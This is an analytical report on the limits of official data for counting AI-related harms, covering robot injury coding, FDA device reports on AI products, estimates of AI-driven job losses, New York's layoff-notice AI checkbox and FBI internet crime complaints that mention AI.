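The number of cases a search finds also depends on what triggers a report. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched OSHA's reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and identified 77 robot accidents, or about ten a year. Ohio alone averaged 54 claims a year. The two figures are compatible because 85% of the Ohio claims led to medical treatment or at most a week off work, and most such injuries would not appear in reports of severe injuries. Sanders and colleagues end by asking for more structured and detailed narratives.

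The wording of the accounts is the greater weakness when identifying AI, because a witness may know that a forklift has no driver but rarely knows whether its software learned from data or follows fixed rules.

### The robot code in the current classification

When Layne wrote, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering exclusive source codes for robots, which would have made keyword searches largely unnecessary. The edition that took effect with the 2023 data has a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure", but the bureau put it under safety controls and equipment instead of in the machinery division. That group, which also includes warning signs and infection-control protocols, is in a division meant to record what contributed to an incident or failed to protect the worker. The machinery division gained a group for flying machines, which covers drones, but the bureau's summary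 of the changes lists no general category for robots there.

A robot that crushes someone will therefore still be coded with a source such as product assembly machinery, and a coder will add the new code only after deciding that the system failed. Schoonover and colleagues describe a 2015 death in Washington State that shows how hard this decision can be. A driverless forklift at a bottling company sensed an obstruction, stopped and sounded an alarm. Investigators believe that a worker crouched under the raised forks, outside the sensor's path, to pull out a piece of plastic. With the plastic gone, the forklift restarted automatically, as designed, and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer instructed users to engage the emergency stop first. One coder could call this a failure of an autonomous system, while another could choose the code for safety practices, which is in the same group.

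The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used the new classification for deaths since the 2023 data, but it does not seem to have publicized a count under the new code. A count of deaths might be too small to publish anyway. Layne had to withhold the type of robot in 13 cases because numbers that low could have identified people. The new figures also would not continue the old series, since they cover failures rather than all robot involvement. To find out whether robot deaths have risen since 2017, someone would have to search the narratives again, and NIOSH needed restricted access to them.

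### Medical devices and the MAUDE database

Medical devices ought to be an easier case, because a report usually names the product and its manufacturer knows whether it contains AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report a death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to. Manufacturers and importers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

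Each report has an event type (death, injury or malfunction) and separate codes for what was wrong with the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the international version of these codes, which has 27 top-level categories. One of them, A11, covers all computer software and does not separate AI systems from other programs. A scheduling bug and a neural network that overlooks a tumor could both go there. The overlooked tumor could also go under A09, for wrong output. If the manufacturer thinks the doctor relied on the software in a way it was not meant for, the 

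overlooked tumor could instead go under A23, for problems of use.

To avoid relying on the codes, researchers start from the FDA's list of AI devices and collect every report on those products. This finds cases in which nobody wrote "AI", but the FDA compiled the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says that it is not comprehensive, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. A keyword search therefore still determines which cases count, but at an earlier stage. The method also brings in many reports that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a report about a jammed arm on a mammography machine will count as a report on an AI device if the machine has a machine-learning component.

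Counts of reports involving AI devices vary accordingly. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 reports on 36 devices. Reuters used a later and longer list of devices and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. Of those, 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share of AI failures could be higher or lower, because some of the 115 will concern ordinary software, and some of the other reports may describe the effects of a faulty model without naming it.

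#### What the event types hide

Babic and colleagues found that 91% of the reports on AI devices had the event type "malfunction", against 77% for devices without AI. Most of this difference remains without the two products that accounted for 594 of the 943 AI device reports, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone app. Of the other 349 reports, 310 (89%) were malfunctions.

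Most of the reports on the laboratory system described it misidentifying a microbe, an error that can be trivial or life-threatening. The event type does not indicate how serious the error was, and Babic and colleagues often could not tell from the rest of the report how serious it was or whether the AI was responsible. They also warn against treating the two products as especially bad, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and there are no figures on how often people use each device.

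Reports on AI devices also had more gaps. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None gave the location of the event, though that field is also empty in 90% of all device reports. These gaps matter more for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. But with so many reports coming from two companies, the differences may reflect those companies' habits, or the fact that one of them sells to consumers, more than anything about AI. The glucose meter's maker wrote in several reports that it had tried and failed to get more details from the customer.

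Where the narratives were detailed enough, some contradicted the event type. Only two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, both involving the glucose meter. In one, a woman had called to report that her husband had died, and it later emerged that his death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing suggested that the meter had contributed. Under the FDA's rule, a report should be classified as a death only if the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused the death. After rereading, the dataset therefore supports a count of zero deaths, which shows that absorption can also make harm look larger.

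A third case is harder to judge. In January 2019 a patient had a computer analysis of blood flow to the heart, which came back negative. The patient later developed severe chest pain, a scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for urgent catheterization. The company filed an injury report, then concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked. Babic and colleagues regard "injury" as the wrong category for this reason. However, the FDA's rules count user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, so the company may have been right to file an injury report. The conclusion that the software was not at fault also comes from the company itself.

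Manufacturers judge their own products in many of these reports. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to screen out false alerts, had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and declined to explain each one fully. Researchers who code these narratives have to decide whether to count all 16 reported failures or only the one Medtronic confirmed.

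#### Errors of use

Many reports on the glucose meter listed "malfunction" as the event type even though the narrative described a mistake by the user, such as testing with expired strips. MAUDE has no event type for use errors. Babic and colleagues cite earlier research on reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that these errors were especially likely to cause harm. Use errors are also not always the user's fault. If a model gives a risk as the logarithm of the odds and a doctor misreads it, the patient gets the wrong diagnosis even though the model worked as designed.

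More recent work suggests that problems with how devices are used are also associated with recalls. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. They combined MAUDE with the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries and asked which problem codes were associated with a recall. The hazard of recall (roughly, the chance of being recalled at any given time) was 3.3 times as high for devices with a reported use problem as for those without one, and 3.1 times as high for devices with reports coded "insufficient information". The software code had no comparably strong association with recall.

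These estimates rest on very few devices. Only 12 recalled devices had a use problem and nine had the "insufficient information" code, and both 95% intervals include the possibility of no association. If the second result holds up, the code reporters pick when nobody knows what happened would be a better warning sign than the code for software.

The same data provide a rough check on non-reporting. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching European safety notice. The team matched by device and manufacturer name, so it may have missed some reports filed under a slightly different product name. But people also fail to report harm, and *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists several reasons: they don't connect the harm with the device, they don't know how to report it, or reporting is not customary where they work.

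#### A surgical navigation system before and after AI

Reports about one product allow a rough comparison before and after AI was added. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device, which had then been on sale for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about the device before the announcement, one of them of an injury, and at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued, claiming that the AI contributed, which Acclarent denies.

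That is an increase from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that a report shows only that the system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

The company is right about what a single report can show, and the FDA itself cautions that reports cannot establish blame and that several may describe one incident. The increase is harder to dismiss, but it has other possible explanations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports would have risen about as much with no change in safety, and Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report. The AI's role in the alleged errors is also unclear. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy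 and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concerned the location of instruments, which may or may not depend on that function. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the number of operations with each version of the software and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong, neither of which is in MAUDE.

Some reports blame the AI outright. One describes the "ai algorithm" in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, as faulty and alleges that it mislabels parts of the fetus. A keyword search would find this report immediately, but it describes no harm to any patient, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, says it does not indicate a safety issue. The TruDi reports of punctured skulls and strokes are far more serious, but much less clear about the software's role.

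#### Failures that no single report can describe

Some failures of medical AI can't be found in the narratives because they are visible only across many patients. A prediction model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of a disease, about 80% turn out to have it. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives 80% to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. The device is plainly defective, but a doctor who sees one of the 70 healthy patients has no reason to file a report, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients given that score would be healthy.

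If the 80% were correct, the chance that three or fewer out of ten patients had the disease would be less than one in a thousand, so ten such results seen together would be enough to suggest a problem. But a MAUDE report concerns one event, and the rules don't require anyone to compare the ten results.

A model can also get worse after it goes on sale without any change to the software. In covariate shift, the patients' characteristics change. A glucose device trained on obese younger men may do worse with older men of normal weight, even if diabetes is equally common in both groups. In concept drift, the relationship between those characteristics and the disease changes, so the same age and blood pressure now indicate a different risk. Neither is a death, an injury or a malfunction in the FDA's sense, and Babic and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to report them in MAUDE.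 They propose quarterly updates from manufacturers instead.

People are also unlikely to report software that is merely useless. If a triage program gives poor advice, emergency room doctors may start to ignore it, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally consider that an adverse event. To detect any of these failures, a researcher would have to compare the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients, and that information is in hospital records, if anyone has kept it.

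## Surveys, announcements and payroll data on jobs lost to AI

Job losses leave fewer records to re-examine than injuries or faulty devices do, because employers rarely have to document why a job ended. Since the Mass Layoff Statistics program closed in 2013, researchers have had to go outside the official categories to estimate how many American jobs AI has eliminated. Some count the job cuts that companies announce, some survey executives, and others compare employment in occupations that AI can affect with employment elsewhere. Their estimates for 2026 range from almost no effect to 1.5 million missing jobs, though AI is only a possible cause of the missing jobs.

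Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different things. The hypothetical insurer bought a language model, dismissed 12 claims clerks, lost seven more to quits and early retirement, and dropped a plan to hire eight trainees. A tally of announcements would include at most the 12 dismissals, and only if the insurer made them public. A survey of firms would record only that employment fell. Payroll data would show 19 fewer clerks. Anyone who could compare the insurer's staffing with what it would have been without the software would count 27 lost jobs, including the eight trainees.

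### What employers announce

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the employers' stated reasons, such as economic conditions, closures or, since 2023, AI. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

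AI's share of announced cuts rose even faster than the count, from under 5% to 21%, because other cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts for the eleven months, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. The 2025 total was unusually high. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government.

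The monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for 142 cuts in December 2025, then 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together supplied 42% of the total for 2026 so far. A few large companies can move the count that much, even if all of them are honest about their reasons, so the sixteenfold rise from October to November does not mean that AI became sixteen times better at replacing people.

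One announcement probably accounts for much of November's figure. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, and gave AI as one reason. Consumer products companies announced more cuts that month than in any other since at least 2012, and the total for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. Many of those jobs may still exist in 2029. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the Challenger count partly because it does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

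Challenger's reasons for job cuts do not overlap, so when an employer names several, someone has to choose one. The list also includes "technological update", a category similar to AI. In its report for July 2025, Challenger put 20,219 of that year's cuts under "technological update" and 10,375 under AI. Some of the "technological update" cuts may well have involved AI, in which case other categories absorb AI-related cuts even in a count that has a category for AI.

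#### Crediting AI for other cuts

Employers also have an incentive to credit AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". Telling investors that software now does the work makes the cuts look like a gain in efficiency rather than a result of weak demand or of hiring too many people in 2021. An employer has less to gain from crediting AI on an official form, such as New York's layoff notice.

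In 2026, job cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts for all other reasons fell by roughly 566,000, or by about 250,000 after subtracting the 2025 cuts that Challenger linked to DOGE. Employers could have produced this pattern by relabeling ordinary cuts as AI cuts, and the fall in other cuts is large enough to allow for a great deal of relabeling. But fewer closings and a better economy would produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the totals how much relabeling took place.

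The criticism became more direct in October 2026, when Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, said that labor data showed no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports her statement and adds that an AI plan looks much like cost cutting if the company can't name the work being redesigned. That is a sensible test for a single layoff. An insurer that can say which claims the model now drafts, and how many clerks used to draft them, has a better case for blaming AI than one that only mentions an "AI transformation".

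Magrini is right about mass replacement. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But the labor data would look much the same even if every employer in the Challenger count had told the truth about why it was cutting jobs. Announced AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while the federal JOLTS survey recorded around 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025. An increase of less than 1% would be very hard to see, particularly since some of the announced cuts will happen years later or not at all.

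### What firms and workers answer

Surveys avoid the selection bias in announcements because they also reach firms with nothing to announce. The largest in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and goes to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business receives it about once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

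The Census Bureau has twice asked, about the previous six months, "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence affect this business's total employment?" Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers:

| Survey period | Increased | Decreased | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

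These percentages probably describe only firms that used AI. In the earlier round, 5.4% reported an effect, but only about 5% of all firms were using AI, so if the percentages covered all firms, practically every user would have had to report a change in staff. If they do cover only users, then in the later round, when 18% of firms used AI, only about one in 280 of all firms said that AI had reduced its employment.

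Even so, the question can miss a lot. Firms report only the direction of the change, not its size, so a bakery that let one person go counts the same as a bank that let go a thousand. A firm that stopped hiring beginners but kept everyone else could truthfully answer "no change". The question also covers only the effects of a firm's own AI use, so it would miss layoffs at a translation agency that lost its clients to chatbots but never used AI itself.

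A smaller survey with different wording found a higher share. In May 2026 the Dallas Fed (2026), one of the regional banks of the US central bank, asked 203 firms that used AI how it had affected their need for workers. About 10% said they needed fewer, five times the share in the Census survey if that figure also refers to AI users. With so few firms, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 15%. Some of the difference may be regional, but "need for workers" is also broader than "total employment". A firm can need fewer people for a year before its headcount falls, or grow without hiring as many as it once would have. Just under 30% of the AI users expected to need fewer workers over the next few years.

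*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these surveys in 2026, which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their own firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

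A 0.7% cut across the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States would eliminate about 950,000 jobs. Firms would need few if any layoffs to do this, because far more than 0.7% of workers leave their jobs voluntarily in any three years, and employers can leave some of those positions empty.

It is unclear how much weight the prediction deserves. Firms have been good at predicting their own use of AI. Around 9% told the Census Bureau at the start of 2025 that they planned to use it within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). But buying software is easier to foresee than its effect on staffing, and the employees whom Yotzov and colleagues cite expected employment to rise by 0.5% rather than fall. Neither group is neutral. Executives may be repeating what they tell investors, and employees may not want to think about losing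 their jobs. The comparison also leaves out people who have already lost their jobs, because they are no longer employees.

Survey answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI by the Census Bureau's measure, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows that weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. In the four-country survey, 69% of executives said their firms used AI. Some employees use chatbots without telling their employers, who then can't report any effect on staffing.

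The Census figures also have a break in series. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Under the new wording, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The reassuring answers about employment therefore predate much of the recent growth in AI use.

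### What payrolls show

Payroll studies do not ask anyone about AI. Researchers give each occupation an exposure score, usually by going through a list of its tasks and judging how many a language model could do or speed up considerably. A paralegal scores high and a roofer low. They then compare how employment in exposed and less exposed occupations changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

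relative change = (exposed jobs after ÷ before) ÷ (less exposed jobs after ÷ before) − 1

Suppose jobs exposed to AI fall from 100 to 92 while less exposed jobs grow from 100 to 106. The relative change is 0.92 ÷ 1.06 − 1, or about −13%, although only 8% of the exposed jobs have gone. The rest of the relative decline comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Headlines about such studies often don't distinguish the relative decline from the actual fall in exposed jobs.

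The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. It uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. The first version, from August 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) describes employers as hiring fewer young workers rather than firing them.

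The Stanford team compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, because exposed occupations might be common in companies that were struggling anyway. If a software company shrinks all its departments equally, the decline doesn't affect the estimate. But the comparison doesn't remove a shock to one occupation across many firms. If companies everywhere had hired too many junior programmers in 2021, the estimate would still show a fall in junior programmers.

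Later research found a similar pattern in hiring. A March 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, points to slower hiring of young people into some exposed roles, with limited effects on unemployment, according to McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that entry to the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022 among people aged 22 to 25. That figure covers only people starting jobs, unlike the Stanford figure of 13%, which covers everyone of that age who has a job.

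#### The case against an AI effect

Timing is the biggest problem for these studies. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to over 4%, and technology companies ended a long hiring boom. Programming and other office jobs that had grown quickly in the boom are also among the most exposed to AI, so the downturn and AI would both be expected to reduce the number of beginners in the same occupations. In September 2023, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. So few firms probably could not have caused a large fall in hiring that year, unless many others held off hiring in anticipation of AI or had employees who were using chatbots unofficially.

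Two other studies, using different methods, found little change. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States had shifted since ChatGPT's release. The shift was not much faster than in the early years of computers or the internet, and it had begun before the release.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) has better information on who used AI. It links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. The effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

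The Danish study is the strongest counterevidence because it measures chatbot use directly, whereas exposure scores only estimate where people could use chatbots. But it only covers the years up to 2024, and an average effect across workers of all ages can be close to zero even if beginners lose pay or work. It is therefore better evidence against a general loss of pay or work than against a decline in entry-level office jobs.

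### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest figure, a shortfall of about 1.5 million white-collar jobs, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the organization RAISE US. They counted about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, compared with the roughly 33.4 million there would have been if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 of the shortfall is the amount by which white-collar employment would have exceeded its April 2023 level on the earlier path.

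The report traces the gap to hiring. Its researchers write of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place". They name AI only as a possible cause, and say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's site, however, presents AI as the cause: "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It brings together AI and tech companies, governors, employers and philanthropies to prepare workers for an economy transformed by AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

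The estimate depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. If white-collar employment had been set to grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019, the gap would shrink by roughly 230,000. With a slowdown of about two-thirds of a point a year, it would disappear. An aging population or more remote work done abroad could slow growth even without AI, and the trend is based on 15 years that include a deep recession and a long recovery.

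The report also has some evidence from job postings that relates more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the wider economy hardly changed. A general slowdown in hiring cannot explain this, because the measure is a share of all postings. However, the average includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, when technology companies may have been unusually willing to hire beginners. The share can also fall if employers turn entry-level postings into mid-level ones by asking for two years' experience, even if they still hire the same people.

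### Which explanations the figures can exclude

A low count of AI job losses could mean that AI cost few people their jobs, that nobody reported the losses, or that they were recorded under another category. Surveys, announcements and payroll data differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Source | Unit | Result | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger count | Announced cut citing AI | 142,393 in January–November 2026 | None of the three |
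| Census Bureau survey | Firm's answer | 2.0% decreased, 2.3% increased | Another name, for effects the firm recognizes |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive's answer | Nine in ten report no effect on employment | Another name, for effects the executive recognizes |
| Stanford payroll study | Young workers' jobs, relative to less exposed occupations | Down 13% by mid-2025 | Non-reporting and another name |
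| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | Job missing from the earlier trend | 1.5 million | Non-reporting and another name |

The true number of jobs cut because of AI could be far above or far below the Challenger count of 142,393, because some employers cut jobs because of AI but call it restructuring or say nothing, while others attribute cuts to AI when it played no part.

The surveys let a firm report an AI effect without choosing between AI and another reason, so the effect can't be counted under the other reason instead. But the firm has to notice the effect and be willing to admit it. Payroll and employment data don't depend on anyone admitting an effect, which makes them the best evidence that fewer young people are getting into occupations exposed to AI. They are weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because they could show a large loss even if AI had little to do with it.

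Adding the figures together would be a mistake, and so would treating the smallest as a check on the largest. The 1.5 million missing jobs are about ten times the AI cuts announced in 2026, but both numbers could be right, because companies don't need to announce jobs they never filled. The surveys are also compatible with a hiring slowdown if many firms that stopped replacing workers who left answered "no change". The Census Bureau could test this because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, its surveys can be linked to records of employment at the same businesses over time. Researchers could then check whether employment grew more slowly at AI users that reported no effect than at similar firms without AI.

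## What happened when an AI question was added to existing forms

An agency that wants to know how often AI plays a part in layoffs or fraud can add a question about it to a form that people already fill in. This costs little, and because the old categories don't change, new figures can still be compared with earlier ones. Three American reporting systems have tried versions of this. New York State put a box about technology on its layoff notices, the FBI began to mark internet crime complaints that mention AI, and a national clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation added a box labeled "Generative AI". New York's count was zero, the FBI's is probably too low, and the clearinghouse's was too high by more than a million.

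### New York's layoff notices

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to notify the state, usually 90 days ahead, if they plan to close a plant or lay off a large number of people. It covers employers with at least 50 full-time employees that plan to lay off 250 of them, or 25 if those make up a third of the workforce at one location, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*.

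Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that New York would use layoff notices to track AI, and in March the Department of Labor added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to the form. An employer who ticks it specifies on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

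No employer has ticked the AI checkbox on New York's WARN notices, as far as the published counts show. By February 2026, 162 employers had filed over 750 notices covering just under 28,300 workers, and none named AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) gave the same result in May and added that no notice had cited automation either. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, repeated in December that no notice had cited AI, but gave no newer total.

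AI may have caused none of these layoffs. The employers gave other reasons, such as economic conditions, a lost contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a move, and many of them were surely telling the truth. The sample is also small. If one in 50 employers had been ready to tick the box, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of these 162 did. The zero therefore suggests that fewer than about 2% of employers who file these notices would name technology as a cause on the form, but it doesn't show whether the rest had nothing to report.

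Officials also usually get a figure close to zero when they ask employers about automation. In the old Mass Layoff Statistics program, employers attributed 3 of 1,294 layoffs in early 2012 to automation. At that rate, one or two of New York's 750 notices would have cited it, so finding none is unremarkable. But the New York box covers any "technological innovation", which is broader than automation, and employers can apparently tick it in addition to giving another reason. It is hard to believe that new software, robots and self-service machines together played no part in any of the 28,300 job losses.

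Another possible explanation is that employers avoid admitting that AI contributed to layoffs. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this reluctance as an obstacle before the form changed. Sarah Rodehorst, the head of a company that sells software for managing layoffs, saw "real reputational risk" in blaming AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). The state posts each notice online with the employer's name, the number of workers and a reason, so a union or a reporter could find a ticked box within days. Employers gain nothing from ticking it, whereas companies in the Challenger count of announced job cuts may hope to impress investors by crediting AI.

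Having a motive to hide AI's role in job cuts does not prove that any company hid it. A researcher could test for this by checking whether any company in the Challenger count that publicly blamed AI for cuts in New York also filed a notice there and left the AI box blank.

The wording of the question may matter just as much. New York did not amend its WARN Act to include the AI disclosure, and The National Law Review points out that employers have no definition of "technological innovation or automation" and may not know whether technology must be the sole reason for layoffs or only a contributing one. Published descriptions of the checkbox also differ. According to The National Law Review, employers say whether technology "contributed to" the layoffs. According to TheWrap, they tick the box if the layoffs are "due to" technology, and according to Entrepreneur, they tick it if technology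 is a reason for the layoffs. In *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), the question is only whether the job losses are "related to" technology.

Suppose an insurer loses a large client, buys a model that drafts claims decisions in the same year, and then lays off 300 clerks. The insurer should tick the box if the wording is "related to", but its lawyer could argue that it need not if the wording is "due to". Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, while The National Law Review says employers may wonder whether it is optional. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The vague wording and this uncertainty make the question easier to avoid, because an employer can leave the box blank without lying.

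Other cases go unrecorded because employers don't have to file the form for small layoffs. In July 2026 a nurses' union blamed AI for the layoffs of 12 nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Twelve layoffs are too few to require a notice, even if the union is right about the cause. The form also lets employers give "Other" as the reason. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) shows that reason for a law firm's notice, posted on November 30, 2026, about closing a site with 731 workers. Nothing suggests that AI was involved, but the entry would look the same if it had been.

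The zero is therefore very weak evidence about AI, though it is somewhat better evidence about the form. Legislators in California and Connecticut have since added AI or technological change to their own layoff rules.

### Internet crime complaints that mention AI

Victims of online fraud, extortion and hacking can file a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with $20.9 billion in losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints. There were 22,364 of them (2.2%), with $893 million in losses (4.3%).

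The FBI does not seem to have asked victims about AI. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) uses a complaint form with detailed fields for bank transfers, cryptocurrency wallets and gift cards, but apparently none for AI. Victims may mention AI in their description of the incident, which can be up to 3,500 characters long.

Afterwards, FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give each one a single crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion. A complaint can also get a descriptor, which is a tag for the tool or medium used in the crime. The descriptor "AI Related" means the information reported "contains a reference to" artificial intelligence.

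The published tables don't quite fit this procedure. A complaint is supposed to have a crime type before it can get a descriptor, but the crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496. The other 8,868 AI-related complaints, or 40%, have the AI descriptor but no crime type in the table. The FBI may have found some of these complaints with an automatic search for certain words, or it may have left some crime types out of its tables. Its definitions cover what the descriptor means but not exactly how complaints got it.

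A complaint can also refer to AI when no AI was involved. A victim who lost money to a fake investment platform might write that the site promised profits from an "AI trading bot". That complaint meets the definition even if the bot never existed and the fraudsters did everything by hand. About a third of the AI-related complaints also refer to cryptocurrency, compared with 18% of all complaints, and that third accounts for 74% of the AI-related losses. Some of these complaints may well involve AI that was advertised but never existed.

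#### Why victims can't tell

The main obstacle to fraud victims reporting AI is that they see only the finished message. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that generative AI makes schemes more believable and can correct human errors. Spelling mistakes and odd phrasing used to give many scam emails away. An email without them looks like one from a careful human writer, so the better the AI works, the less likely the victim is to mention it. The form's warning that false information can lead to a fine or prison may also discourage guessing. Victims have little reason to hide AI, though, and being fooled by a cloned voice may even be less embarrassing than being fooled by a stranger.

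The share of complaints that refer to AI varies widely by crime type:

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence or romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
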